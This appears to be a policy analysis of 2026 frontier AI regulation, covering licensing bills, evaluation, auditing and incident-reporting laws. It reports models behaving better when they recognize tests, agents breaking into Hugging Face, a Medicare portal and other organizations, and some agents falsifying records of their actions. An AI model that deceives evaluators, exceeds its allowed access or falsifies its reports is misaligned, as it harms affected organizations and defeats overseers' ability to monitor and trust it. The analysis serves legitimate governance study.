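The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations rather than AI models. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

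A developer would not need the verifier's approval before training or releasing a model. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the federal courts in Washington.

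This puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a staged licence puts it on the developer. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a licensing regulator withholds permission, but the Secretary of Commerce would have no grounds to act. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

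Ninety days is also short. In Gan's scenario, the final model needs 5.8 halvings. In 90 days, a developer could achieve one halving if it put all its computing power into safety research, or a reduction of about 22% if it put in the usual 5%. The fine for defying an order, up to $10 million per violation per day, could reach $900 million per violation over 90 days. That would not deter the developer in the earlier bond example, which stood to gain $2 billion from an early release, though wilful violations would also be criminal.

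Anthropic's draft bill would create a narrower power to suspend models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report of 16 October that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before suspending a model, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from doing so. Depending on its exact wording, the draft might therefore have prevented a suspension like the one Anthropic experienced in June.

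The court order and the shorter list of dangers make Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The $1 billion and 50-person figures come from California's law and appear in both bills, so they don't account for the difference. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that the incidents that leading AI labs have recently disclosed did not cause over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

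Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their models. Reuters, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), could not determine what would count as reasonable. The strictest proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

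None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. Instead, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. The revised bill would let states keep stricter laws, which the original would have overridden in several areas. When Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared ten days later, Trahan had not released the full text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

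Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump opposes new rules for AI. Overriding his veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so if everyone votes, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. For now, the AI companies have only a voluntary accord with Trump, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as relying largely on internal and external auditors.

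### Where a licence can fail

A licensing regulator may not know enough to make good decisions. Approval regulation partly addresses this by requiring the developer to produce the evidence, but that evidence may not exist. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, a developer that simply slowed down to stay under the ceiling would finish 25 months late, or 52 months late at a quarter of the assumed productivity.

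The regulator could instead control something it can observe, such as the shares of computing power that go to capability research and safety research. This would make the date when development finishes predictable, but not the level of danger. Gan considers a rule that holds capability research to about 8% of computing power and gives safety research 25%. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model.

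Even then, a one-year pause at the start would lower the probability by 4.7 percentage points. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so the developer would later pass more quickly through the most dangerous levels. This result assumes that hurrying does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, the rush after a refusal could increase the risk.

Any scheme in which developers choose and pay their own inspectors risks capture, where a regulator or inspector comes to serve the industry it oversees. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wanted its contract renewed would still have a reason to be lenient.

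The FRONTIER Act has a stronger safeguard. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had checked turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a solution. This should work for common failures but would do less about a danger that appears once in decades, because a lenient verifier could stay in business for years before anyone noticed. Having the regulator assign verifiers and collect their fees would remove more of the temptation to be lenient.

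Delay is the most obvious drawback of a licence, and it affects safe models as well as dangerous ones. A deadline for the regulator's decision might help less than it seems because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments a firm has to run beforehand, not from the agency's decision. Faster and more reliable tests would therefore save more time than faster decisions, and limited release would let some customers benefit from a model while testing continued. Neither helps if a foreign rival needs no licence, which is why Gan's model includes a deadline.

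Developers could also train models that never reach a gate. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts later modifications as well as the original training run, so a developer could not avoid it by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. But the bill allows officials only to raise this threshold. If better algorithms let developers train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, officials could not lower the threshold to cover it.

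Thresholds tied to revenue can miss new models too. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system offered to others only if its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If that description is right, a newly released model would be exempt, however capable it was.

Licensing a model only at release does not address the danger it poses while the company is using it internally. In July 2026, an AI agent built on OpenAI's models, including one the company had not released, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation. Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the bill might not have covered it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others.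 The Secretary's orders under the FRONTIER Act could cover internal use, but only after a finding that catastrophe was imminent.

A staged licence requires a developer to get permission before using a model internally, but the Hugging Face breach shows that even this can be too late. The developer has to test the model's dangerous capabilities to get that permission, and the tests themselves can go wrong. The permission to train would therefore also have to set security rules for testing, before anyone knew what the finished model could do.

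## Mandatory evaluation before and after release

Staged licences, safety bonds tied to certification, and risk-weighted capital requirements all depend on tests of the model. Mandatory evaluation makes those tests compulsory.

### What an evaluation measures

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or correct a mistake in a biology experiment. Evaluators also measure a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful, such as whether it deceives its user or takes actions beyond its task. They also measure how well the developer's safeguards hold up against people who try to get around them.

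A developer needs all three results because different dangers depend on different combinations of them. A model that could help a terrorist adds little danger while its safeguards hold, but more if a thief copies it and removes them. Safeguards against misuse by customers do not protect against a model that deceives the developer's own staff.

If a model succeeds in a capability test, it has the capability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because the evaluators may have given the model poor tools or too little time, and someone else may get better results from it later. Propensity tests predict real behaviour only to the extent that they resemble real use.

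Even an accurate capability test covers only part of the danger. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from a success. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success does $10 million in damage. Expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, expected harm rises to $400 million, so the model adds $300 million. A laboratory test helps to estimate the change in P but gives little information about how many more people will try.

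The added harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply it by an exposure scalar, which they set at 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's servers. Unlike u, it can exceed 1, because people who download a model can modify it and remove its protections. If the scalar were 0.2 for vetted customers and 3 for published weights, the added harm would be $60 million and $900 million respectively. A result that justifies a limited release may therefore not justify a wider one.

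### When a test lowers the hazard

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models but also fails 10% of the safe ones. The second column shows the results if the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models.

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail | 80 | 40 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 60 |
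| Safe models that fail | 90 | 90 |
| Safe models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Share of passing models that are dangerous | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Share of failing models that are dangerous | 47% | 31% |

Before the test, each of these models has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Passing the better test lowers that chance to 2.4%, which is useful but far from proof of safety. Failing is also inconclusive, since more than half of the models that fail the better test are safe.

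Suppose a dangerous model carries a hazard of 5% a month and a safe one carries none. The best estimate of λ for an untested model is 0.5% a month. With the better test, the estimate falls to about 0.12% for a model that passes and rises to 2.4% for one that fails. But testing lowers the hazard only if failing models are kept off the market. If the developers release all 1,000 models anyway, the average hazard is still 0.5%. If the regulator blocks every failing model, the average falls to 0.1%, or to 0.3% if the test catches only 40% of dangerous models.

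Some companies provide for a test in their policies without specifying what happens afterward. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Of the twelve published safety policies it covered, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

A developer can also repair a model that fails, which is better than a refusal if the repair works. Suppose that developers repair all 170 models that fail the better test, and all of them then pass. If half of the 80 dangerous ones have become safe and the other half have only learned to pass, 60 of the 1,000 released models are dangerous. The average hazard has fallen from 0.5% to 0.3% a month, and nobody has lost a useful product. But 6% of the models that pass are now dangerous, compared with 2.4% when failing models are refused. A regulator can reduce this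 problem by keeping some tests secret from developers.

Testing has to continue after release because the danger can change. Customers connect the model to new tools, the developer updates it, and users find better ways to get results from it. Some faults are also too rare to find in advance. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations has a 99% chance of passing a test of 1,000 conversations. In a month with 10 million customer conversations, it will misbehave about 100 times.

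How often to repeat the tests depends on how quickly hazard accumulates. Suppose a new tool makes a released model dangerous at some random time and adds 1% a month to the hazard, and each later test has an 80% chance of catching the change. With yearly tests, the danger lasts nine months on average and adds 0.09 to H. With quarterly tests, it lasts a little over two months and adds about 0.02. More frequent testing helps only if the developer can withdraw or repair the model, which it cannot do with copies that other people have downloaded.

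### How reliable the results are

The fall in detection from 80% to 40% could go unnoticed because the overall pass rate would rise only from 83% to 87%. A regulator might still believe that 2.4% of passing models were dangerous when the true figure was 6.9%.

Evaluation awareness is one possible cause, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). During an experimental OpenAI training run, the model showed increasing awareness that it was being evaluated. The study also found evidence that this awareness affects results, since models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they did not.

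When a model can tell that it is being tested, it is harder to know whether a repair has worked. Training against covert behaviour reduced its rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. Apollo and OpenAI could not rule out that awareness of the tests explained part of the improvement. The models in the study date from 2025, so the size of the effect could be quite different today. Test awareness matters most for propensity tests, because it distorts a capability test only if the model deliberately does badly.

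Capability tests can fail to produce a single answer even when the model performs at its full ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it reported three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust. If a licence had set its limit between the lowest and highest figures, the model would have passed or failed depending on which one the regulator used. The regulator would at least have to fix the method before the test, because a developer that could choose afterwards would choose the method that gave the lowest figure.

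Even a clear test result is of little use if nobody has agreed which results are too dangerous. Anterola and colleagues find that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and often rely on private tests that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk depends on what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add, so the same model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's. Anthropic's earlier policy left its cyber threshold and the matching safeguards undecided. The company dropped the cyber category in February 2026 and still runs the tests, but it has not committed to responding with particular safeguards.

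Anterola and colleagues propose replacing these thresholds with a common minimum based on expected harm. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. A model that increased cybercrime by 1% would add $5 billion a year based on the global estimate and $0.17 billion based on the reported losses. Anterola and colleagues describe their own success rates and exposure scalars as illustrative.

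For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support any numerical threshold. This gap is serious because a biological attack could cause one of the largest losses of any misuse of AI. A regulator can still act on a worrying test result, but it cannot yet justify a specific cutoff score for blocking a release.

Their third proposed threshold, for AI that automates AI research, is based on the trend in AI progress rather than on expected harm. It would apply when a model breaks the past trend, which in Gan's formula would be a jump in Ḟ. A break in the trend is easier to measure than the harm from faster progress, but it may not be clear until the faster progress has begun.

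### Licence terms that keep unsafe developers out

A regulator with an imperfect test could try to design the licence so that developers with unsafe products do not apply. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study when this is possible. In their model, a developer pays an entry fee C, and the regulator then tests its product. The licence caps what the developer may charge for the product at π(z), where z is the evidence from the test.

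The terms have to meet two conditions. A non-compliant developer must not expect to recover its fee under any licence on offer, so that it stays out of the market. A compliant developer must expect to earn more than the fee under at least one licence, so that it enters.

Suppose the earlier test, which passes 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, carries a $1 billion fee. A developer that passes may earn up to $5 billion, and one that fails earns nothing. A developer that knows its model is dangerous can expect to earn at most $1 billion (20% of $5 billion), which only covers the fee, so it has no reason to apply. A developer that knows its model is safe can expect up to $4.5 billion, so it has a strong reason to apply.

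This is closely related to a hypothesis test in statistics. The regulator assumes that a product is non-compliant and grants a valuable licence only if the evidence against that assumption is strong. If a non-compliant product has probability α of passing, the reward for passing can be at most C/α, where C is the fee. With α at 20%, the reward can be up to five times the fee. A test that wrongly passed 5% of dangerous models would allow a reward of up to twenty times the fee. Singh and colleagues show that a regulator can build suitable licence terms from a collection of such tests.

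The terms fail if the test is worse than the regulator thinks. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, a developer with a dangerous model expects to earn $3 billion for its $1 billion fee, so it will apply. To deter that developer, the regulator would have to lower the maximum earnings to about $1.7 billion or raise the fee to $3 billion. Large fees, like large bonds, would also exclude start-ups.

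Singh and colleagues prove that perfect terms exist if and only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a closed, convex set, known as a credal set. Convexity means that a random mixture of two non-compliant products is also non-compliant. Many sensible rules lack this property. Suppose a medical AI must be at least 70% accurate for each of two groups of patients. One model is 90% accurate for the first group and 60% for the second, and another model has the opposite results. Both break the rule, but a service that picks one of them at random for each patient is 75% accurate for both groups and complies.

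The same difficulty affects a checklist. If a model has to pass separate tests for cyber risk, biological risk and deception, it is non-compliant when it fails any of them. Even if each test has a convex set of failures, the combined set usually is not convex. The regulator can treat mixtures of those failures as failures too, but it will then keep out some developers that comply with every test.

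For catastrophic risk, a bigger limitation is that the basic result applies to a developer that knows whether its product complies. A developer that thought its model had a 90% chance of being dangerous would see a 27% chance of passing the first test and expect to earn $1.35 billion, so it would still pay the $1 billion fee. These terms deter only a developer that is almost certain its model is dangerous, and overconfidence is a large part of the problem with frontier AI. Singh and colleagues' experiments concern fairness rules and models that rely on irrelevant features of their data, so they provide no direct evidence about catastrophes.

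### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers may sign voluntarily, describes one way to comply. Signatories evaluate their models before release and continue to assess them afterwards. They also have to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it makes the duty depend on the supply of qualified evaluators.

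Evaluation capacity is limited in many places. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions and organization than in technical evaluation and verification.

Illinois has the strictest audit requirement of any US state. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). From January 2028, the act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year. The comparable laws in California and New York do not require such audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

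The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on its framework and public reports, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may bar it from copying them or taking them off the premises. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit within 30 days.

This kind of audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework and does not evaluate the model itself. The developer writes the framework and chooses the thresholds, so a company could get a good report by following lenient ones. The audit can still reveal that a company skipped its promised tests or ignored their results. But audits happen only once a year, so Gan's 18-month development period would contain one or two, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months.

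Audits also create legal risks for the developer. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on audits, warns that regulators and courts could use the findings as evidence, and recommends that companies review the role of legal privilege. If developers respond by having their lawyers control what the auditor writes, the audit will be less useful to the engineers who have to fix the problems.

California has instead regulated the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Despite the headline, neither law requires a developer to have an audit. The text of *SB 813* (2026), reproduced by GovBuddy, expressly rules out such a requirement, and Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, describes it as a voluntary framework.

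Under SB 813, a state agency designates independent verification organizations, which must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the court may consider an audit that meets the state's standards, but the audit does not decide the case. This gives developers some reason to volunteer for audits, though it is weakest for catastrophes, because liability does so little to deter them.

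From January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, allows only registered auditors to audit the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces official summaries of the bill, which show that legislators weakened one of its safeguards. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from doing so only while they are taking part in the audit.

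BSA, a trade association for software companies, called SB 813 premature because California had no general requirement for AI audits. There is a case for developing auditors first, since a state that required audits before qualified auditors existed would probably get bad audits. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's 2025 transparency law, that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. They value evidence about AI risks partly because it would help legislators write better rules later.

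Newsom then issued an executive order on 18 September that brought some deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The agency now has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations. The order also asked for advice on placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies, where they could observe a model before anyone outside used it.

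### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The Illinois law and SB 813 both let companies pay the organizations that check them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An evaluator that wants repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient, as it would under Anthropic's draft bill.

The case for private verifiers is that they may know more than the state. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarizes this view before criticizing it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes that governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators, which would compete to oversee developers. Dean Ball argues for a similar arrangement, which he likens to bank supervision. Competition should encourage verifiers to develop better tests and keep them current.

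The FRONTIER Act takes this approach. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

But competition improves safety only if developers want the strictest verifier, and a developer in a hurry may prefer a lenient one. The Institute for Law & AI's essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money.

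Suppose, for example, that an evaluator earns a profit of $10 million a year from a developer, and that a lenient report makes the developer 20 percentage points more likely to rehire it. Leniency then raises the evaluator's expected profit by $2 million. If leniency also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the evaluator's $100 million business, the evaluator's expected loss is only $0.1 million. An insurer that had to pay out $2 billion after the catastrophe would have an expected loss of $2 million from the same added risk, so it has twenty times as much financial reason to be careful.

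The insurer could still be too lenient. If it makes $40 million a year from the policy, the same 20 percentage points are worth $8 million, four times its expected loss. Its payout is also capped at $2 billion, so it would bear little of the loss from a $500 billion catastrophe, which is a version of the judgment-proof problem. An insurer can charge a risky developer more instead of only passing or failing it, but this advantage is lost if the developer can buy cheaper cover elsewhere. The industry-wide mutual that Trout favours would remove the cheaper rival, but the developers it insures would own it.

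A regulator could avoid much of the conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a fund to which developers contribute. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a similar reform in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

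This is better evidence than the theoretical arguments for either verifiers or insurers, and an AI regulator could copy all three parts of the reform. But the rechecks would be less effective for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the pollution and check the auditors' reports against it. Repeating an AI evaluation would expose an evaluator that had invented its results, but not a danger that the test could not detect.

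## Disclosure of incidents

Evaluations miss some dangers that become apparent only when people use the model. Incident disclosure requires developers to report these dangers. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, and a near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not.

For incident reporting to make anyone safer, someone has to notice the event, judge that it meets the legal definition and tell the right authority in time. Investigators then have to find the cause, and the developer has to repair the model or stop using it. A 24-hour deadline achieves little if the developer takes three months to notice the event or if nobody investigates the report.

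### How a report lowers the hazard

An incident report adds to other developers' safety knowledge (S). It can also lead the developer or a regulator to withdraw a dangerous model sooner, so the state hazard lasts fewer months.

Suppose five developers' models share a fault that adds 0.1% a month to the hazard at each company. One developer reports an incident, so the regulator makes it withdraw its model after one month instead of four, which lowers the cumulative hazard (H) by 0.003. If the regulator also warns the other four developers, and they repair the fault after one month instead of the ten they would have needed on their own, H falls by another 0.036.

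In this example, the warning is worth twelve times as much as the withdrawal because all five models share the fault, and it would be worth nothing if no other model had it.

Disclosure comes too late for a first event that is itself catastrophic. Its value depends on smaller events with the same causes, the warning shots that Weil's punitive damages also rely on. Suppose a fault causes N smaller incidents for every catastrophe, at random times, and developers remove it as soon as someone reports one of them. The chance that the catastrophe comes before the first report is

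1 / (1 + rN)

where r is the share of incidents that someone detects and reports.

| Smaller incidents per catastrophe (N) | All reported | 20% reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9% | 33% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Better reporting therefore makes the most difference when there are only a few warnings. The formula also assumes that the repair removes the common cause. If a model breaks out of its test environment and the developer only strengthens the environment, the warnings may stop without the model becoming much safer.

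### What the laws require

In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed similar laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
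| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What developers must report | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same four categories | Four similar categories | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
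| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough to believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours, on a similar test | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Civil penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

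All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois requirements as substantially the same as those in the other two states. The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

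The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that trained a frontier model and concealed an incident would break either law but could not be fined under it for failing to report.

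A more serious weakness is that the state laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, or an AI agent escaped and attacked another company's computers, the developer would often not have to report it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* and its accompanying recommendations for California point out that only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. Even then, the developer must decide whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which it can rarely judge with confidence.

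The institute would replace that judgment with events developers can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. Developers would report these events whether or not harm followed, along with near misses they considered important. California's governor has already ordered state officials to recommend a new definition that covers loss of control.

### The European definition and unreleased models

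Lawmakers wrote the EU's definition of a serious incident for complete AI systems, such as a medical device or a hiring tool, and then applied it unchanged to general-purpose models. The Institute for Law & AI explains that "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects, so a cyberattack that damages nothing physical might not count as a serious incident. The Californian and New York laws expressly include intangible property, but property damage counts only if it exceeds $1 billion.

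The European Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice has similar wording. The institute argues that this wording covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. That reading is sensible, but neither document binds the courts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, so it does not settle the question either.

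Unreleased models are even harder to cover, because the AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market. For example, an internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part.

The EU definition includes incidents that a model contributed to indirectly, so the institute argues that Sol's involvement made the breach reportable and that a useful report also had to describe the internal model. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no clear duty to report an equally dangerous attack. The institute proposes extending the duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial and foreseeable effect in the EU, but doubts whether current law allows this.

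California's law applies to internal use but, like the FRONTIER Act, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's internal model exceeded that amount. The institute would therefore require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

### What happens to a report

An incident report in California must include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. Illinois requires similar information, according to Morrison Foerster. An official would learn from these facts that something had gone wrong, but probably not why. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but SB 53 does not authorize it to order a technical investigation or demand a follow-up.

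The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It has no authority to send them to other developers, who might have the same fault. The public gets only an annual summary without names, starting in January 2027. In the example with five developers, California's law could help achieve the 0.003 reduction but would do little to achieve the 0.036 reduction.

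New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also lets New York's office share reports with other government bodies, but it does not provide for warnings to developers. The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting California send confidential alerts to companies that share a reported weakness. Its proposal would also let the state compel records and testimony and make developers preserve evidence for five years.

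Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, and California protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The institute warns that a developer can limit what it reveals by assessing less.

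AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But a legal definition of an incident is itself a detailed rule and can also go out of date. California could reduce this problem by letting its emergency office add categories of incident without new legislation. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie report, also want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

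### The disclosures of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested these arrangements. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and moved to contain them.

OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it started. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have shortened that delay. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. Detection mattered at least as much as the deadline, which is why the Institute for Law & AI also wants developers to be required to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

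OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the EU's AI Office. On 26 August, it published its own account, and METR and the AI safety organization Redwood published independent ones. About 1,200 agents were involved, about 700 joined the attack, and some falsified records of their own actions. Other developers could learn much more from these reports than from the short description that California requires, but OpenAI's cooperation with the outside investigators went well beyond any state reporting duty.

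On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations with faulty settings. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that these evaluations dated back to April, so the earliest may have taken place more than three months before the disclosure. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

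Anthropic's first disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's incident may have prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests, which is how disclosure should add to S, but the timing alone does not prove it. The two companies had similar failures within a few months, which suggests that a warning from either could have helped the other.

The slowest disclosure of the three concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. If OpenAI had reported the breach within 72 hours, the government could have started checking and securing the portal sooner.

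The American laws might not have required such a report, even if they had all been in force and the portal had been in the United States. Access to a government website counts as an incident under their definitions only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office.

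OpenAI also did not tell the AI Office that in May its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages. If OpenAI had noticed and reported this at once, the office would have had about two months' warning before the Hugging Face attack. It is less certain that a regulator would have understood the warning or had the power to act on it.

### Why developers may stay silent

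A developer that reports an incident may face lawsuits, bad publicity and demands to withdraw its product. Suppose these would cost it $50 million, and an incident it conceals has a 20% chance of coming to light. If California then fines it the maximum of $1 million, concealing the incident costs an expected $10.2 million (20% of $51 million), which is $39.8 million less than reporting it.

The European penalty is much stronger. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million for concealing an incident, which raises the expected cost of concealment to $130 million. This is more than the $50 million cost of reporting, so the company would report.

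Fining the developer for the incident itself can reverse that result. Suppose the regulator also imposes a $600 million fine for the conduct that caused the incident, even if the developer reports the incident. Reporting now costs $650 million for certain. Concealment costs an expected $250 million, because the developer still has a 20% chance of paying both fines and the other $50 million. If the regulator waives the fine for the conduct when companies report promptly, reporting costs $50 million again and becomes the cheaper choice.

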